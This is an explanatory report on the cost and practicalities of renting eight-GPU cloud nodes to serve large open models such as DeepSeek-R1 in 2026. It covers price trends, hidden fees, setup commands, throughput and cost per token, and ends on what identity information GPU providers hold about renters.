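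List prices also rose, but by less. Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, announced increases for 1 October, which Asianet Newsable also reported. The next table compares Nebius's increases with the changes at Lambda and RunPod, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Provider | Period in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | January to mid-October | 2.99 to 3.99 | not listed | 4.99 to 6.69 |
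| RunPod | 20 July to 21 November | 2.99 to 4.39 | 4.39 to 5.29 | 5.89 to 7.99 |
| Nebius | before and after 1 October | 3.85 to 4.50 | 4.50 to 5.40 | 7.15 to 8.50 |

Ornn's figures rose faster partly because they started low. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that Ornn's index had the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March, less than half of what Lambda had charged in January. Six weeks later it was at $4.95, roughly Lambda's January price. Much of that increase came from the end of a steep discount that customers paying list prices had never received. Ornn's 160% increase therefore doesn't mean that RunPod or Lambda charges two and a half times as much as it did in January.

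Measured price changes also depend on which providers are included. Peterson's average H200 list price across 11 providers rose only 1.9% between 5 August and 3 November. He records just two recent increases, at Nebius and RunPod, and the average includes hyperscalers whose rates were already around $8 to $11.

SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand from coding agents such as Claude Code, from image and video generation, and from people running open models such as GLM and Kimi. Memory chip prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI companies renewed contracts on old H100s instead of releasing them. SemiAnalysis sells data on GPU prices and arranges some rentals itself, so it stands to gain from excitement about the market, but the price increases at AWS, Nebius and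 RunPod support its general account.

### Advertised and transaction prices

An index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour per GPU on 16 October, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers was $3.53 for the week of 12–18 October (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). For eight GPUs, the difference is about $6 an hour.

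The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, whereas the median counts every listing equally. Suppose one provider rents out 1,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 and another rents out 100 at $4.00. The volume-weighted average is $2.64, but the median of the two advertised prices is $3.25. Large customers can often negotiate, and most customers avoid expensive listings when they can, so the transaction price should be lower.

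The two measures also cover different products. The index includes only H100 SXMs from neoclouds, and it adjusts unusual values. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly and doesn't name the publisher of either, which makes their methods hard to check. According to SemiAnalysis, most GPU rentals by volume are under negotiated contracts of six months or more, and published prices often change only after contract prices do.

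Someone who wants a single node for an afternoon has little bargaining power and should budget for the advertised price. RunPod and Lambda both charge more than the $3.53 median for an H100 SXM. The transaction index is more useful for judging price trends. It fell 1.8% in the week to 16 October but was 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier.

### What the hourly rate leaves out

A renter also pays for disk space, and sometimes for data transfer and tax. DeepSeek-V3's weights need roughly 700 GB. RunPod charges $0.10 per gigabyte a month for disk space on a running pod, so storing the weights adds about ten cents an hour to a node that costs $42 an hour. If the renter stops the pod and keeps its volume disk, the rate doubles to $0.20, and storing the weights costs about $140 a month. Network storage, which exists independently of the pod, would cost about $49 a month. Lambda includes 22 terabytes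 of disk with each eight-GPU node.

Vast.ai keeps charging for storage while an instance is stopped, until the customer deletes the instance. Hosts can also charge for data transfer in both directions. At a hypothetical two cents per gigabyte, downloading the weights once would cost $14, while sending text to and from the model afterwards would cost almost nothing. Lambda doesn't charge for data that leaves its servers. RunPod listed no transfer fees in either direction in an earlier version of its price list, from 2025.

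Lambda's prices exclude sales tax and VAT. With 20% VAT, its eight-H100 node would cost $38.30 an hour instead of $31.92. AWS adds a fee for some operating systems, though not for Linux.

Some rentals require money upfront. A provider's minimum deposit of prepaid credit may not last long on an eight-GPU node. Ten dollars would last 14 minutes on RunPod's eight H200s. Reserved instances on Vast.ai, Capacity Blocks at AWS and clusters at Lambda all require a larger commitment. The hourly rate also applies while the model's weights are downloading and loading.

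### How much interruptions matter

When a provider interrupts a rental, the server loses any unfinished requests and the model in its GPU memory. The files may survive on disk, as they do on Vast.ai, but the server has to load the weights again. Interruptible nodes are therefore a poor choice for a service that other people depend on. They suit work that can be saved in stages, such as running a model on thousands of documents.

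For that kind of work, the lower price can be worth even frequent interruptions. If each interruption wastes half an hour of paid time on reloading and repeated work, and they come every five hours on average, the renter loses a tenth of the time they pay for. At half the on-demand price, each useful hour then costs about 56% of the normal rate. The saving disappears only when interruptions come once an hour. This leaves out the wait for a node to become free again, which adds nothing to the GPU bill but could delay the work by hours or days.

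The large clouds sell interruptible capacity too, under names such as "spot". IntuitionLabs found Microsoft's eight-H100 machine at a spot price of $18.17 an hour, 82% below the on-demand price. CoreWeave, another neocloud, charged $34.11 an hour for eight interruptible B200s, compared with $68.80 on demand, according to Beam. These discounts can vanish when GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for interruptible B200s at AWS, close to the on-demand rate of $14.24 that Beam later listed.

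On-demand rentals can also end unexpectedly. A Vast.ai offer has a maximum duration, which customers can see before they rent, and when that time is up the host may extend the rental or stop it. Machines can also break down. A data-centre operator is more likely than a hobbyist to have spare parts and staff on site, which is one reason to check a host's reliability score.

### Who can read the renter's data

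The person who controls a server can generally read the files on its disks and, with more effort, the contents of its memory. An open model's weights aren't secret, but the renter's prompts, the model's answers and any passwords on the machine may be. Encrypting the disk gives only limited protection, because the server needs the key in memory while it runs.

The marketplace Vast.ai doesn't name the provider behind a machine, so the renter may be trusting somebody they can't identify. Its filter for more secure data centres reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

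Staff at a professional data centre could technically read the same data, but their employer has contracts to honour and a reputation to lose, and outsiders may have checked its procedures. Lambda, for example, advertises a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an independent auditor examines a company's controls over a period of time. RunPod's Secure Cloud falls in between. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes it as a set of partnerships with data centres, so the people with access to the hardware may work for a company the customer has never heard of.

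Confidential computing reduces the need to trust the host. The processor and GPUs isolate the renter's data and encrypt it when it leaves the protected hardware, so the host's operating system can't read it. Before sending anything sensitive, the renter uses remote attestation to check that this protection is on, rather than relying on the host's assurance. The hardware provides a signed report on its configuration and the software it started, and the renter checks that the report matches what they expect.

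Confidential computing requires recent chips and a host that has set them up correctly. For a full-size model, the protection also has to cover all eight GPUs and the connections between them. RunPod and Lambda don't list it as an option on their price lists, so a customer who needs it would have to ask. Even with it, the renter has to trust the chip makers and their own software, and the host can switch the machine off at any time. It also prevents an honest provider from inspecting a rental it suspects of misuse.

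## From an empty node to a running model

Suppose someone wants to run DeepSeek-R1 on eight H200s, which have enough memory for its FP8 weights. The renter picks a machine, starts the serving software, downloads the weights, loads them into the GPUs and sends a test request. The steps are the same for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and size. The provider charges for all eight GPUs during the download, even though they are idle. The costs below assume RunPod's November price of $42.32 an hour, or about 71 cents a minute.

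### Choosing a machine

R1's files total about 690 GB. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the model show 163 weight files and a total download of 641.3 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). The serving software needs space too, so a one-terabyte disk is a sensible choice.

On Vast.ai, customers get a 10 GB disk unless they ask for more, and according to the company's *Storage Overview*, they can't enlarge it later. RunPod gives each pod two disks. It wipes the container disk whenever the pod stops, but keeps the volume disk, which appears as the folder `/workspace`, until the customer deletes the pod. vLLM and SGLang normally save downloads in the user's home directory, which is on the container disk. Unless the renter points them to `/workspace`, the model weights will be lost the first time the pod stops.

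The connection speed can matter as much as the hourly price. The weights are roughly 700 GB, or 5,600 gigabits, so downloading them at 1 Gbit/s takes about 93 minutes and costs $66 in idle GPU time. At 10 Gbit/s, the download takes about 9 minutes and costs $7. Even if the node with the faster connection cost $10 an hour more, it would be cheaper overall for sessions of up to nearly six hours.

Downloads may not reach the advertised speed. In NVIDIA's example, the files took 63 minutes to arrive, an average of about 1.5 Gbit/s. The download program can also limit the speed. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) reports copying a model from Amazon's storage at about 0.4 gigabytes per second with the standard tool and 3.75 with an optimised one. Amazon also limits any single connection to 5 Gbit/s, so it helps to use a program that opens several at once.

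### Starting the server

vLLM and SGLang come as container images. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and keeps it separate from the rest of the machine. On Vast.ai and RunPod, the rental itself is a container, so the customer chooses the image when ordering. On a Lambda instance, the customer starts the container with a program called Docker.

Dominguez's *Deploy DeepSeek-R1 671B on 8x NVIDIA H200 with SGLang* does this with only three commands: one to download the SGLang image, one to start the container and one to launch the model. The second command gives the container access to the GPUs, a folder for the weights and the machine's shared memory. The processes that control the GPUs need this memory to coordinate, and Vultr, a cloud company, warns that GPU communication fails without it.

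With vLLM, the command to launch the model can look like this:

```
vllm serve deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1 \
  --trust-remote-code \
  --max-model-len 65536 \
  --tensor-parallel-size 8 \
  --enable-expert-parallel
```

The first line names the model, which vLLM downloads from Hugging Face if its files aren't on the disk yet. All the options except `--max-model-len` come from vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3*, which recommends the same settings for V3 and R1.

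The `--trust-remote-code` flag lets vLLM run Python files that come with the weights. These files could contain any code, so DeepSeek's own download is safer than a stranger's copy.

`--tensor-parallel-size 8` turns on tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs. Without it, vLLM would try to put the whole model on one GPU and run out of memory. The SGLang equivalent is `--tp 8`.

The `--enable-expert-parallel` option changes how the GPUs divide the experts. With tensor parallelism alone, every GPU holds an eighth of each expert. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds 32 whole experts out of a layer's 256 routed experts, and each token's data goes to the GPUs that have its experts. GPUs handle a few whole matrices more efficiently than many thin slices. However, if many tokens need experts on the same GPU, the other seven wait for it. The model also runs without this option.

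`--max-model-len` limits the combined length of a request's prompt and answer. Without it, vLLM uses the model's maximum of 163,840 tokens, which an H200 node has room for. In Vultr's test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on eight B200s, vLLM had 75.23 GiB for the KV cache and could store 1,149,440 tokens. That is about 70 KB per token, which matches the figure calculated earlier from DeepSeek-V3's design. At this rate, the 43 GB available on each H200 can hold about 610,000 tokens, or three requests of the maximum length. A lower limit is mainly useful on a shared server, where a few very long requests could delay everyone else's.

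The command doesn't mention FP8 because the download includes a configuration file that specifies the weights' format. DeepSeek's weights also come with the scaling factors that FP8 needs, one for each block of 128 by 128 weights, so the serving program can use the weights as they are. A quantization option is meant for 16-bit weights that the program should compress while loading.

Vultr's guide to V3.2 turns on FP8 quantization and describes the original weights as BF16. The files it uses can't be BF16, because 685 billion BF16 parameters would take up about 1,370 GB and Vultr gives the download size as about 642 GB. The FP8 option was probably redundant.

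SGLang uses DeepSeek's module for predicting several tokens at once only when the operator adds `--speculative-algorithm EAGLE`. SGLang's developers measured 1.8 times the output speed with this setting for one request at a time on eight H200s.

### Loading and warm-up

Once the weights are on the disk, the serving program copies them into GPU memory. vLLM's *Loading Model Weights with InstantTensor* reports that this took 160 seconds for R1 on eight H200s with the default loader and 15.3 seconds with InstantTensor, an add-on that reads the files in parallel.

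Loading can take much longer when storage is slow. On some clusters, NVIDIA found that each file took 12 to 13 seconds to load, or about 35 minutes for all 163. The example in its instructions keeps the weights on shared network storage, which may partly explain the slow loading.

The program then compiles some of its GPU code, known as kernels, for the particular chip. This takes around 10 minutes for DeepSeek's models, according to SGLang's manual, and about 5 minutes for V3.2 on B200s, according to Vultr. The program saves the compiled kernels, so later launches are faster. Sinitambirivoutin and colleagues, who run models for the AI developer H Company, found that saved compilation files cut the start-up time of a 235-billion-parameter model from 14 minutes 56 seconds to 4 minutes 53 seconds. The files took up 8.5 GB. They work only with the same model, type of GPU and parallelism settings,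 and must be on a disk that keeps its contents.

The table combines these figures for a first start. The time for the container image also comes from H Company.

| Step | Fast connection and disk | Slow connection and disk |
|---|---|---|
| Download the container image | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Download the weights | 9 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Load the weights into the GPUs | 3 minutes | 35 minutes |
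| Compile the kernels | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | about 20 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |

The GPUs would cost about $14 in the first case and $99 in the second. The slow case is pessimistic because it assumes every step is slow. H Company's engineers needed up to 27 minutes to start a 397-billion-parameter FP8 model on eight GPUs before they improved their system. A beginner may need longer, since a typing mistake in the launch command can mean loading the model again.

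### Testing and shutting down

The log shows "Application startup complete" when the server is ready. The renter can then send a short question from a second terminal. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide for DeepSeek R1 on TensorRT LLM* suggests "Where is New York?", with the answer limited to 16 tokens.

The first request is often slow because the program is still preparing some of its code. In Dominguez's test of R1, the GPUs took 1.9 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on the first run and 0.2 seconds on the second. The model then wrote about 48 tokens per second for a single user. That test used an early version of SGLang, so a similar node that runs much slower today probably has a fault or a bad setting.

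Both serving programs accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so many existing chat and coding tools can use the server once the renter enters its address. If the address is public, strangers can use the server too, so the renter should set an access key or connect through SSH, an encrypted connection to the machine.

When the work is done, the renter copies the results elsewhere and ends the rental. Closing the terminal or quitting vLLM doesn't stop the charges, and a node left on overnight for ten hours costs $423. Stopping the instance ends the GPU charges, while deleting it also ends any disk charge but erases the files. On Vast.ai, the renter's script can stop the instance from within when an unattended job finishes.

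RunPod stops all of an account's pods when the balance reaches zero, and deletes those without a network volume, along with their data.

### Keeping the weights between sessions

A RunPod network volume for R1's weights costs about $49 a month. It pays for itself if it saves the renter one download a month at 1 Gbit/s, or eight at 10 Gbit/s. The volume also has to be reasonably fast. If loading the weights from it took 35 minutes instead of three, each start would cost an extra $23, and downloading them again over a fast connection would be cheaper. RunPod sells a faster type of network volume with up to three times the throughput.

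The renter can also avoid paying for eight idle GPUs during the download by attaching the network volume to a cheap pod, downloading the weights there, and then attaching the volume to the eight-GPU pod. On a single H100 PCIe at $2.89 an hour, even a 93-minute download costs about $4.50. RunPod offers network volumes only in its Secure Cloud, and customers have to attach them when they create a pod.

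Weights stored on a Vast.ai volume stay on one physical machine, and those on a RunPod network volume stay in one data centre. If other customers have taken all the suitable GPUs there, the renter has to download the weights again elsewhere. RunPod now also has global volumes, which pods in any data centre can use, and recommends them for data that many pods read, such as model weights.

### Common failures

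Checking a machine before starting the download takes a minute. The command `nvidia-smi` lists the GPUs and the driver version, `nvidia-smi topo -m` shows how the GPUs are connected, and `df -h` shows the free disk space. If something is wrong, the renter can return the machine before paying for an hour of downloading.

**If the disk is too small**, the download stops partway, and the server then fails to start because files are missing. SGLang's manual suggests checking for an incomplete download whenever the server reports errors at launch. RunPod lets customers enlarge a disk, but changing a running pod resets it and erases everything outside `/workspace`.

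A container brings its own software libraries but uses the host's GPU driver, so a new image may not work on a machine with an old driver. Neutree's *vLLM v0.24.0 reports "NVIDIA driver too old" during startup* describes this problem on machines with drivers older than version 580. In a report on RunPod's command-line tool, the user TimPietruskyRunPod complained that customers couldn't request a minimum driver version and sometimes got machines whose drivers were too old for their image. Renters generally can't update the host's driver, so they need an older image or a different host.

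**The link between GPUs may be slow** because the server has plug-in cards instead of the eight-GPU board, or because the software fails to use the fast link. Programs don't always report this. H Company's engineers once found data moving between servers at 1.8 Gbit/s because a library didn't match the network driver and the software had silently switched to an ordinary connection. Fixing this raised the speed to 341 Gbit/s. Such a problem can also occur inside a node, and the easiest way to notice it is to compare the model's output speed with a published test.

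**Running out of memory.** An error that mentions CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, usually means GPU memory is full, while a "killed process" message suggests that the server's ordinary memory is full. vLLM reserves space for the cache when it starts, so long texts are more likely to make other requests wait than to crash the server. Vultr advises operators to watch for cache use above 90% and for waiting requests. Operators can then set stricter limits on requests.

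Each GPU holds part of the model, so if one fails, the model stops running. According to NVIDIA's instructions, an "invalid device ordinal" error usually means a GPU is hanging. If a restart doesn't help, the renter needs another machine.

**Loading takes too long.** A program may time out while the model's weights are still loading. NVIDIA's benchmark sometimes stopped this way without an error message. In SGLang, `--dist-timeout 3600` raises one of these timeouts to an hour.

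### How much skill it takes

Someone who can use a Linux command line and read an error log can do all of this without writing a program or understanding how the model works. Vultr's *DeepSeek R1 0528* gives one command that starts an updated version of R1 on eight B200s, and the user only fills in a Hugging Face access token. Using several machines is harder. AWS's *Deploy DeepSeek-R1-0528 (671B) on Amazon EKS using vLLM* is labeled "Expert" and spreads the model over two nodes with Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines.

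Templates set the container image, network port and start command in advance. The customer still has to choose a suitable machine, wait for the weights and end the rental. The customer should also check which model the template loads. Vast.ai's vLLM template loads an 8-billion-parameter distilled model unless the customer changes the model name. RunPod lists a template for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 but notes that it uses a 4-bit version. Someone who wants the FP8 weights on either platform is better off with a general vLLM or SGLang template and the settings above.

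SkyPilot, an open-source program, can also rent and set up the cloud machine. Its example for the full R1 is a single file that requests eight GPUs and a 1,024 GB disk, then starts the model. SkyPilot also works with Vast.ai, according to *Vast.ai GPUs Can Now Be Rented Through SkyPilot*.

AI coding agents can do some of the remaining work. SkillsMP, a site that collects instructions for such agents, has a copy of Vast.ai's instructions. These explain how to create an instance and which of its states cost money, and warn the agent not to keep waiting for a machine that has gone offline.

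## Speed, cost per token and the total bill

A rented node costs the same per hour whether it serves one person or fifty, so the cost per token depends mostly on how many requests share it. The examples below use RunPod's November price for eight H200s, $5.29 per GPU-hour, or $42.32 an hour for the node, before tax.

### Why one user leaves most of a node idle

To generate one token, the GPUs have to read all the weights used to compute it, which is about 37 GB for DeepSeek-R1 in FP8. Eight H200s can together read 38.4 TB per second from memory, so this takes about 1 millisecond. A single user could therefore in theory receive around 1,000 tokens per second.

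Real speeds are far lower. In the single-user test of R1 described earlier, the model generated about 48 tokens per second, or one every 21 milliseconds, so reading the weights needed only about 5% of that time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) attributes such gaps to delays rather than a lack of bandwidth. A serving program normally runs a model as thousands of separate kernels, one after another, and each takes time to start, finish and synchronise. TileRT avoids much of this delay by compiling the whole model into one continuously running kernel. It reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s with GLM-5.1, an earlier version of GLM-5.3, but it supports few models and handles only one request at a time.

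Most operators use the idle capacity for other requests instead. With batching, the GPUs compute the next token of many requests in the same pass, so the requests share the delays and the time spent reading the weights. The extra arithmetic adds little time at first. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and an H200 can perform roughly 400 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. About 200 tokens could therefore use the same weight before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

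Requests to an MoE model share fewer of the weights the GPUs read because they need different experts. About 654 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters are in the routed experts. If the router chose at random, 64 requests would together use about 87% of the experts in each layer. The GPUs would read about 585 GB per pass, or 9 GB per token, which is a quarter of the 37 GB per token they read for a lone user.

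Prompt tokens are cheaper to process than answer tokens are to generate. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the GPUs can process hundreds or thousands of its tokens in one pass. They have to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

### Speed per user and total throughput

Each request slows down as others join the batch, but the node's total output rises. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis tested R1 on one node of eight H200s with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. *Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results*, by the GitHub user asb, lists the speeds from that test. Each request received 85.7 tokens per second when four ran at once, and 31.8 when 64 did. The node therefore produced about six times as many tokens per second with 64 requests as with four. At RunPod's price, that lowers the cost of a million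 output tokens from about $34 to $6, ignoring the short wait before each answer begins.

Both speeds are faster than most people read, but R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens, the user waits 40 seconds for the answer at 50 tokens per second and more than a minute at 30.

An operator can push total throughput so high that each user's output becomes too slow for conversation. In Dominguez's single-node test of DeepSeek-V3, each user received about 1.5 tokens per second at the heaviest load, compared with about 7 at the lightest. The slower rate might still be acceptable for an overnight job.

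### DeepSeek-R1 on eight H200s

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* (2026) reports 982 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. The test used the FP8 weights, SGLang, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis publishes the settings and logs of each run of its benchmark, now called InferenceX.

This figure includes input tokens, which make up about eight of every nine tokens counted. At this rate, a whole node processes 7,856 tokens per second, about 873 of them output. That is enough for about 17 simultaneous users at 50 output tokens per second each.

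The highest throughput in the same results was 2,965 tokens per second per GPU, but it probably required several nodes, so a person who rents one shouldn't expect to reach it. SemiAnalysis doesn't give the number of GPUs behind each figure, but some of the 161 configurations span several nodes, and some use separate GPUs for prompts and answers. The 982 figure probably comes from one node, because it used ordinary SGLang, which ran on a single H200 node in all of asb's results. In December 2025, vLLM's developers reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 on a cluster of several nodes.

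The user counts in SemiAnalysis' data can help identify multi-node runs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,591 tokens per second per H200, again at 50 tokens per second per user, with about 73 users. Together, those users would receive about 3,650 output tokens per second. Eight H200s at the stated rate would produce only about 1,400 output tokens per second, so the result must come from a larger system.

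Multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens at once, also raises throughput. SemiAnalysis' *H200 FP8* reports a 27% gain at 84 tokens per second per user, with user counts consistent with one node. At 39 tokens per second per user, it reports a 93% gain, but the result with multi-token prediction had about 128 users and the one without it had 22, so some of the gain probably comes from additional nodes.

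### Cost per token

The formula for the cost per token needs only a price and a throughput:

cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

At full load, the R1 example gives

$5.29 × 1,000,000 ÷ (982 × 3,600) = $1.50.

SemiAnalysis estimates $0.34 to $0.58 for the same throughput because it assumes a price of $1.22 to $2.05 per GPU-hour. The $1.22 is what a very large cloud company would pay to own the hardware. The $2.05 is a retail rental price, but RunPod charges more than two and a half times that.

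The next table shows the formula's results for the other speeds SemiAnalysis measured. The number of users is calculated from the throughput, assuming one node of eight GPUs.

| Speed per user | Tokens per second per GPU, input and output | Users on one node | Cost per million tokens, input and output | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens per second | 1,388 | about 41 | $1.06 | $9.53 |
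| 50 tokens per second | 982 | about 17 | $1.50 | $13.47 |
| 75 tokens per second | 647 | about 8 | $2.27 | $20.44 |
| 100 tokens per second | 249 | about 2 | $5.90 | $53.11 |

The last column divides the whole bill by the output tokens alone. It is nine times the previous column because each prompt is eight times as long as its answer. The last row is less certain than the others because that run used different software and may have used more than one node.

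Someone who has the node to themselves and receives 50 tokens per second pays

$42.32 × 1,000,000 ÷ (50 × 3,600) = $235

per million output tokens. Comparing this with the $1.50 above would exaggerate the difference, because the $1.50 figure also counts input. The comparable full-load cost is $13.47, about one-seventeenth of what the lone user pays, because about 17 people share the node.

A faster setup can bring a lone user's cost below $235. In a May 2026 NVIDIA test, DeepSeek V4 Pro generated about 134 tokens per second for one user on eight H200s with multi-token prediction turned on. At that speed, a million output tokens would cost roughly $90, still several times the cost on a shared node.

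### Newer models and chips

DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than R1 but costs about the same per token on B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* (2026) reports 1,599 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second per user, with the same prompt and answer lengths as in the R1 test. RunPod charges $7.99 per GPU-hour for a B200, so a million tokens, input and output combined, cost about $1.39. The run used ordinary vLLM, which suggests a single node, though SemiAnalysis doesn't confirm this.

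V4 Pro also fits on eight H200s but may run much less efficiently on them. In NVIDIA's tests, the H200s processed about 225 tokens per second per GPU when four users received 61 tokens per second each. At that throughput, a million tokens cost about $6.50. The H200 tests date from early May, shortly after the preview version came out, while the B200 tests ran between June and August, so better software probably explains part of the difference. Still, anyone planning to serve V4 Pro to many users should test an H200 node before committing to it.

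For R1, the choice of chip matters less. SemiAnalysis measured 68% more throughput on B200s than on H200s at 128 tokens per second per user. There were few enough users that both results could have come from single nodes. RunPod charges 51% more for the B200, so its cost per token is only about 10% lower.

The number format can matter more than the chip. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* (2026) compares two 4-bit versions of these Kimi models on the same B200s. At 40 tokens per second per user, the version in NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, cost 61% less per token than the INT4 version. A researcher who needs the developer's original weights can't simply switch to the cheapest format.

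Some published throughput figures are far higher because they count cached tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* (2026) reports 71,955 tokens per second per GPU, 45 times the B200 figure, but it uses a different test, AgentX, which replays the activity of coding agents. An agent sends its whole history with every request, typically about 140,000 tokens, and the server already has most of the intermediate results in its KV cache. Those tokens count towards the total even though the GPUs barely process them again. The figure is useful for planning to run coding agents, but it doesn't mean that a B300 generates text 45 times as fast as a B200.

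### How many users cut the cost tenfold

Each user's output slows as others join the server, so it takes more than ten users to cut the cost per token to a tenth of what one user pays alone. Ten would be enough if every user, including a lone one, received a steady 50 tokens per second. The R1 node can serve about 17 people at that speed.

NVIDIA's measurements of V4 Pro on four B300s show how quickly the cost falls. These tests also used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The costs are based on RunPod's price of about $9 per GPU-hour.

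| Simultaneous requests | Speed per user, tokens per second | Tokens per second per GPU, input and output | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 286 | $8.73 |
| 4 | 103 | 850 | $2.94 |
| 8 | 77 | 1,222 | $2.05 |
| 16 | 54 | 1,785 | $1.40 |
| 32 | 36 | 2,363 | $1.06 |
| 64 | 32 | 4,012 | $0.62 |

The cost falls to a tenth of its starting value between 32 and 64 requests, at about 42 by interpolation. Most of the saving comes by eight requests, when the cost has fallen by more than three-quarters and each user still gets 77 tokens per second.

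The number depends heavily on the prompts and the hardware. It was only about 24 with 1,000-token prompts on the same four B300s. It was about 156 with the longer prompts on eight H200s, but each user then received only about 8 tokens per second. These estimates are also rough because they rely on tests with few data points.

Simultaneous requests are those the node is working on at a given moment, so their number can differ from the number of users. If people spend a fifth of their time waiting for the model and the rest reading or typing, 42 simultaneous requests correspond to about 210 people, but one person's script can also send 42 requests at once.

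### Three budgets

The following budgets are for R1 on RunPod's eight H200s. The first start takes 20 minutes, which assumes a fast connection and disk.

The GPUs cost $183 for four hours of use and 20 minutes of set-up. A one-terabyte disk adds less than a dollar, bringing the total to $184. With a slow connection and disk, set-up takes two hours longer and the total rises to about $269.

**A working week** here is eight hours of use a day for five days. The renter keeps the weights on a network volume and shuts the node down every evening. Each start after the first takes about 10 minutes, because the node no longer has to download the weights. The GPUs cost $1,737 for about 41 hours, and a week's storage costs about $11. Leaving the node on from Monday morning to Friday afternoon would cost about $4,400. Shutting it down saves more than $2,600, but another customer may have rented the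 node by morning.

Running the server without interruption for 30 days (720 hours) costs $30,470 for the GPUs, plus $100 for a one-terabyte disk. The GPUs would cost about $22,000 at the Vast.ai price in the earlier table and about $45,000 at AWS's on-demand rate.

| Budget | Total bill | Cost per million output tokens, one request at 50 tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens, full load |
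|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour session | $184 | $255 | $14.60 |
| Working week | $1,748 | $243 | $13.90 |
| Month without interruption | $30,570 | $236 | $13.50 |

The cost per token is similar in all three cases because set-up and storage add little to the bill, only about 8% even in the four-hour session. A renter can save far more by keeping the node busy.

### The effect of utilisation

The table's single-user figures apply only when the model generates text continuously, which rarely happens when a person chats with it. If someone asks 30 questions an hour and each reply is 800 tokens long, including reasoning, a model running at 50 tokens per second generates text for only eight minutes of each hour. Over the four-hour session, it produces 96,000 tokens at a cost of about $1,900 per million tokens, or $1.53 per answer.

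The same applies to a service with many customers. If its node averages 10% of its full-load throughput over the month, the cost is about $135 per million output tokens instead of $13.50. Demand usually varies during the day, so a node large enough for the busiest hour will be partly idle at night. The operator could fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent.

One person can also fill a node with a large batch of documents. Suppose a researcher wants R1 to write summaries of about 1,000 tokens each for 10,000 documents of 8,000 tokens. At the full-load rate of 7,856 tokens per second, the job takes about 3.2 hours and costs $135, plus $14 for set-up. If the script waited for each summary before sending the next document, generating the summaries alone would take nearly 56 hours at 50 tokens per second and cost about $2,350. Because nobody is reading the summaries as they are generated,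 the researcher could accept a slower 30 tokens per second per request. The server could then process more requests at once, finishing the job in about 2.3 hours for $95.

Results for real documents will differ, because the benchmark uses prompts of similar length and keeps the node under a steady load. Long documents take up more of the KV cache, so fewer fit in a batch. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the server can reuse its cache for that part and finish sooner. A trial with a few hundred of those documents would give a much better estimate than the benchmark.

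Companies that host R1 spread the cost of each node over many customers and charge by the token. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving it costs well under a dollar per million tokens, so hosted access should be much cheaper than renting for anyone who can't keep a whole node busy.

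## What a provider asks before it rents out a node

A provider may hold a customer's email address, a payment record, a name and address that the customer typed in, or an identity document that someone has checked. Some of these would help an investigator much more than others. People often claim that customers can rent powerful GPUs online without really identifying themselves, but whether that is true depends on what counts as identification.

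### Four kinds of identity evidence

If a company traces an attack on its network to a server at a GPU provider, the provider can look up which account was renting the server at the time. What investigators can learn next depends on the information the provider holds about that account.

If a customer clicks the link in a confirmation email, the provider knows that they can read mail sent to that address but doesn't know their name. Investigators can ask the email company for a recovery phone number or login records, usually with a court order. Some customers log in through Google or GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RunPod's *Privacy Policy* (2025) mentions that the company may receive the customer's username and profile picture from such an account. A GitHub account that someone has used at work for years could quickly identify them.

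A rental company that knows very little about a customer may still hold a payment record that leads to a verified person. RunPod's card details are collected directly by payment processors such as Stripe. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Stripe receives the payer's contact and payment details along with information about the transaction. Investigators can go to the bank that issued the card, which will normally have verified the account holder's identity. However, the account holder may not be the renter, since the card could be stolen or belong to an employer with hundreds of staff.

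The name and address a customer types in give investigators something to search for immediately, but they may be false or out of date. They are more credible if they match the card's billing details.

A checked identity document gives the most direct link between an account and a legal person. The provider can have another company do the check. Stripe, for example, sells a service that compares a document such as a driving licence with the person presenting it. Anthropic uses a company called Persona for identity checks on Claude users. Persona collects and holds the ID and a selfie. Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Persona must eventually delete them, so an investigator who arrives late may find nothing. The check also shows only who passed it, and somebody else may have used the account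 since.

Investigators also need the provider's cooperation. RunPod's policy allows it to give personal information to the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate, for example to answer a subpoena or investigate illegal activity.

### What renters have to provide

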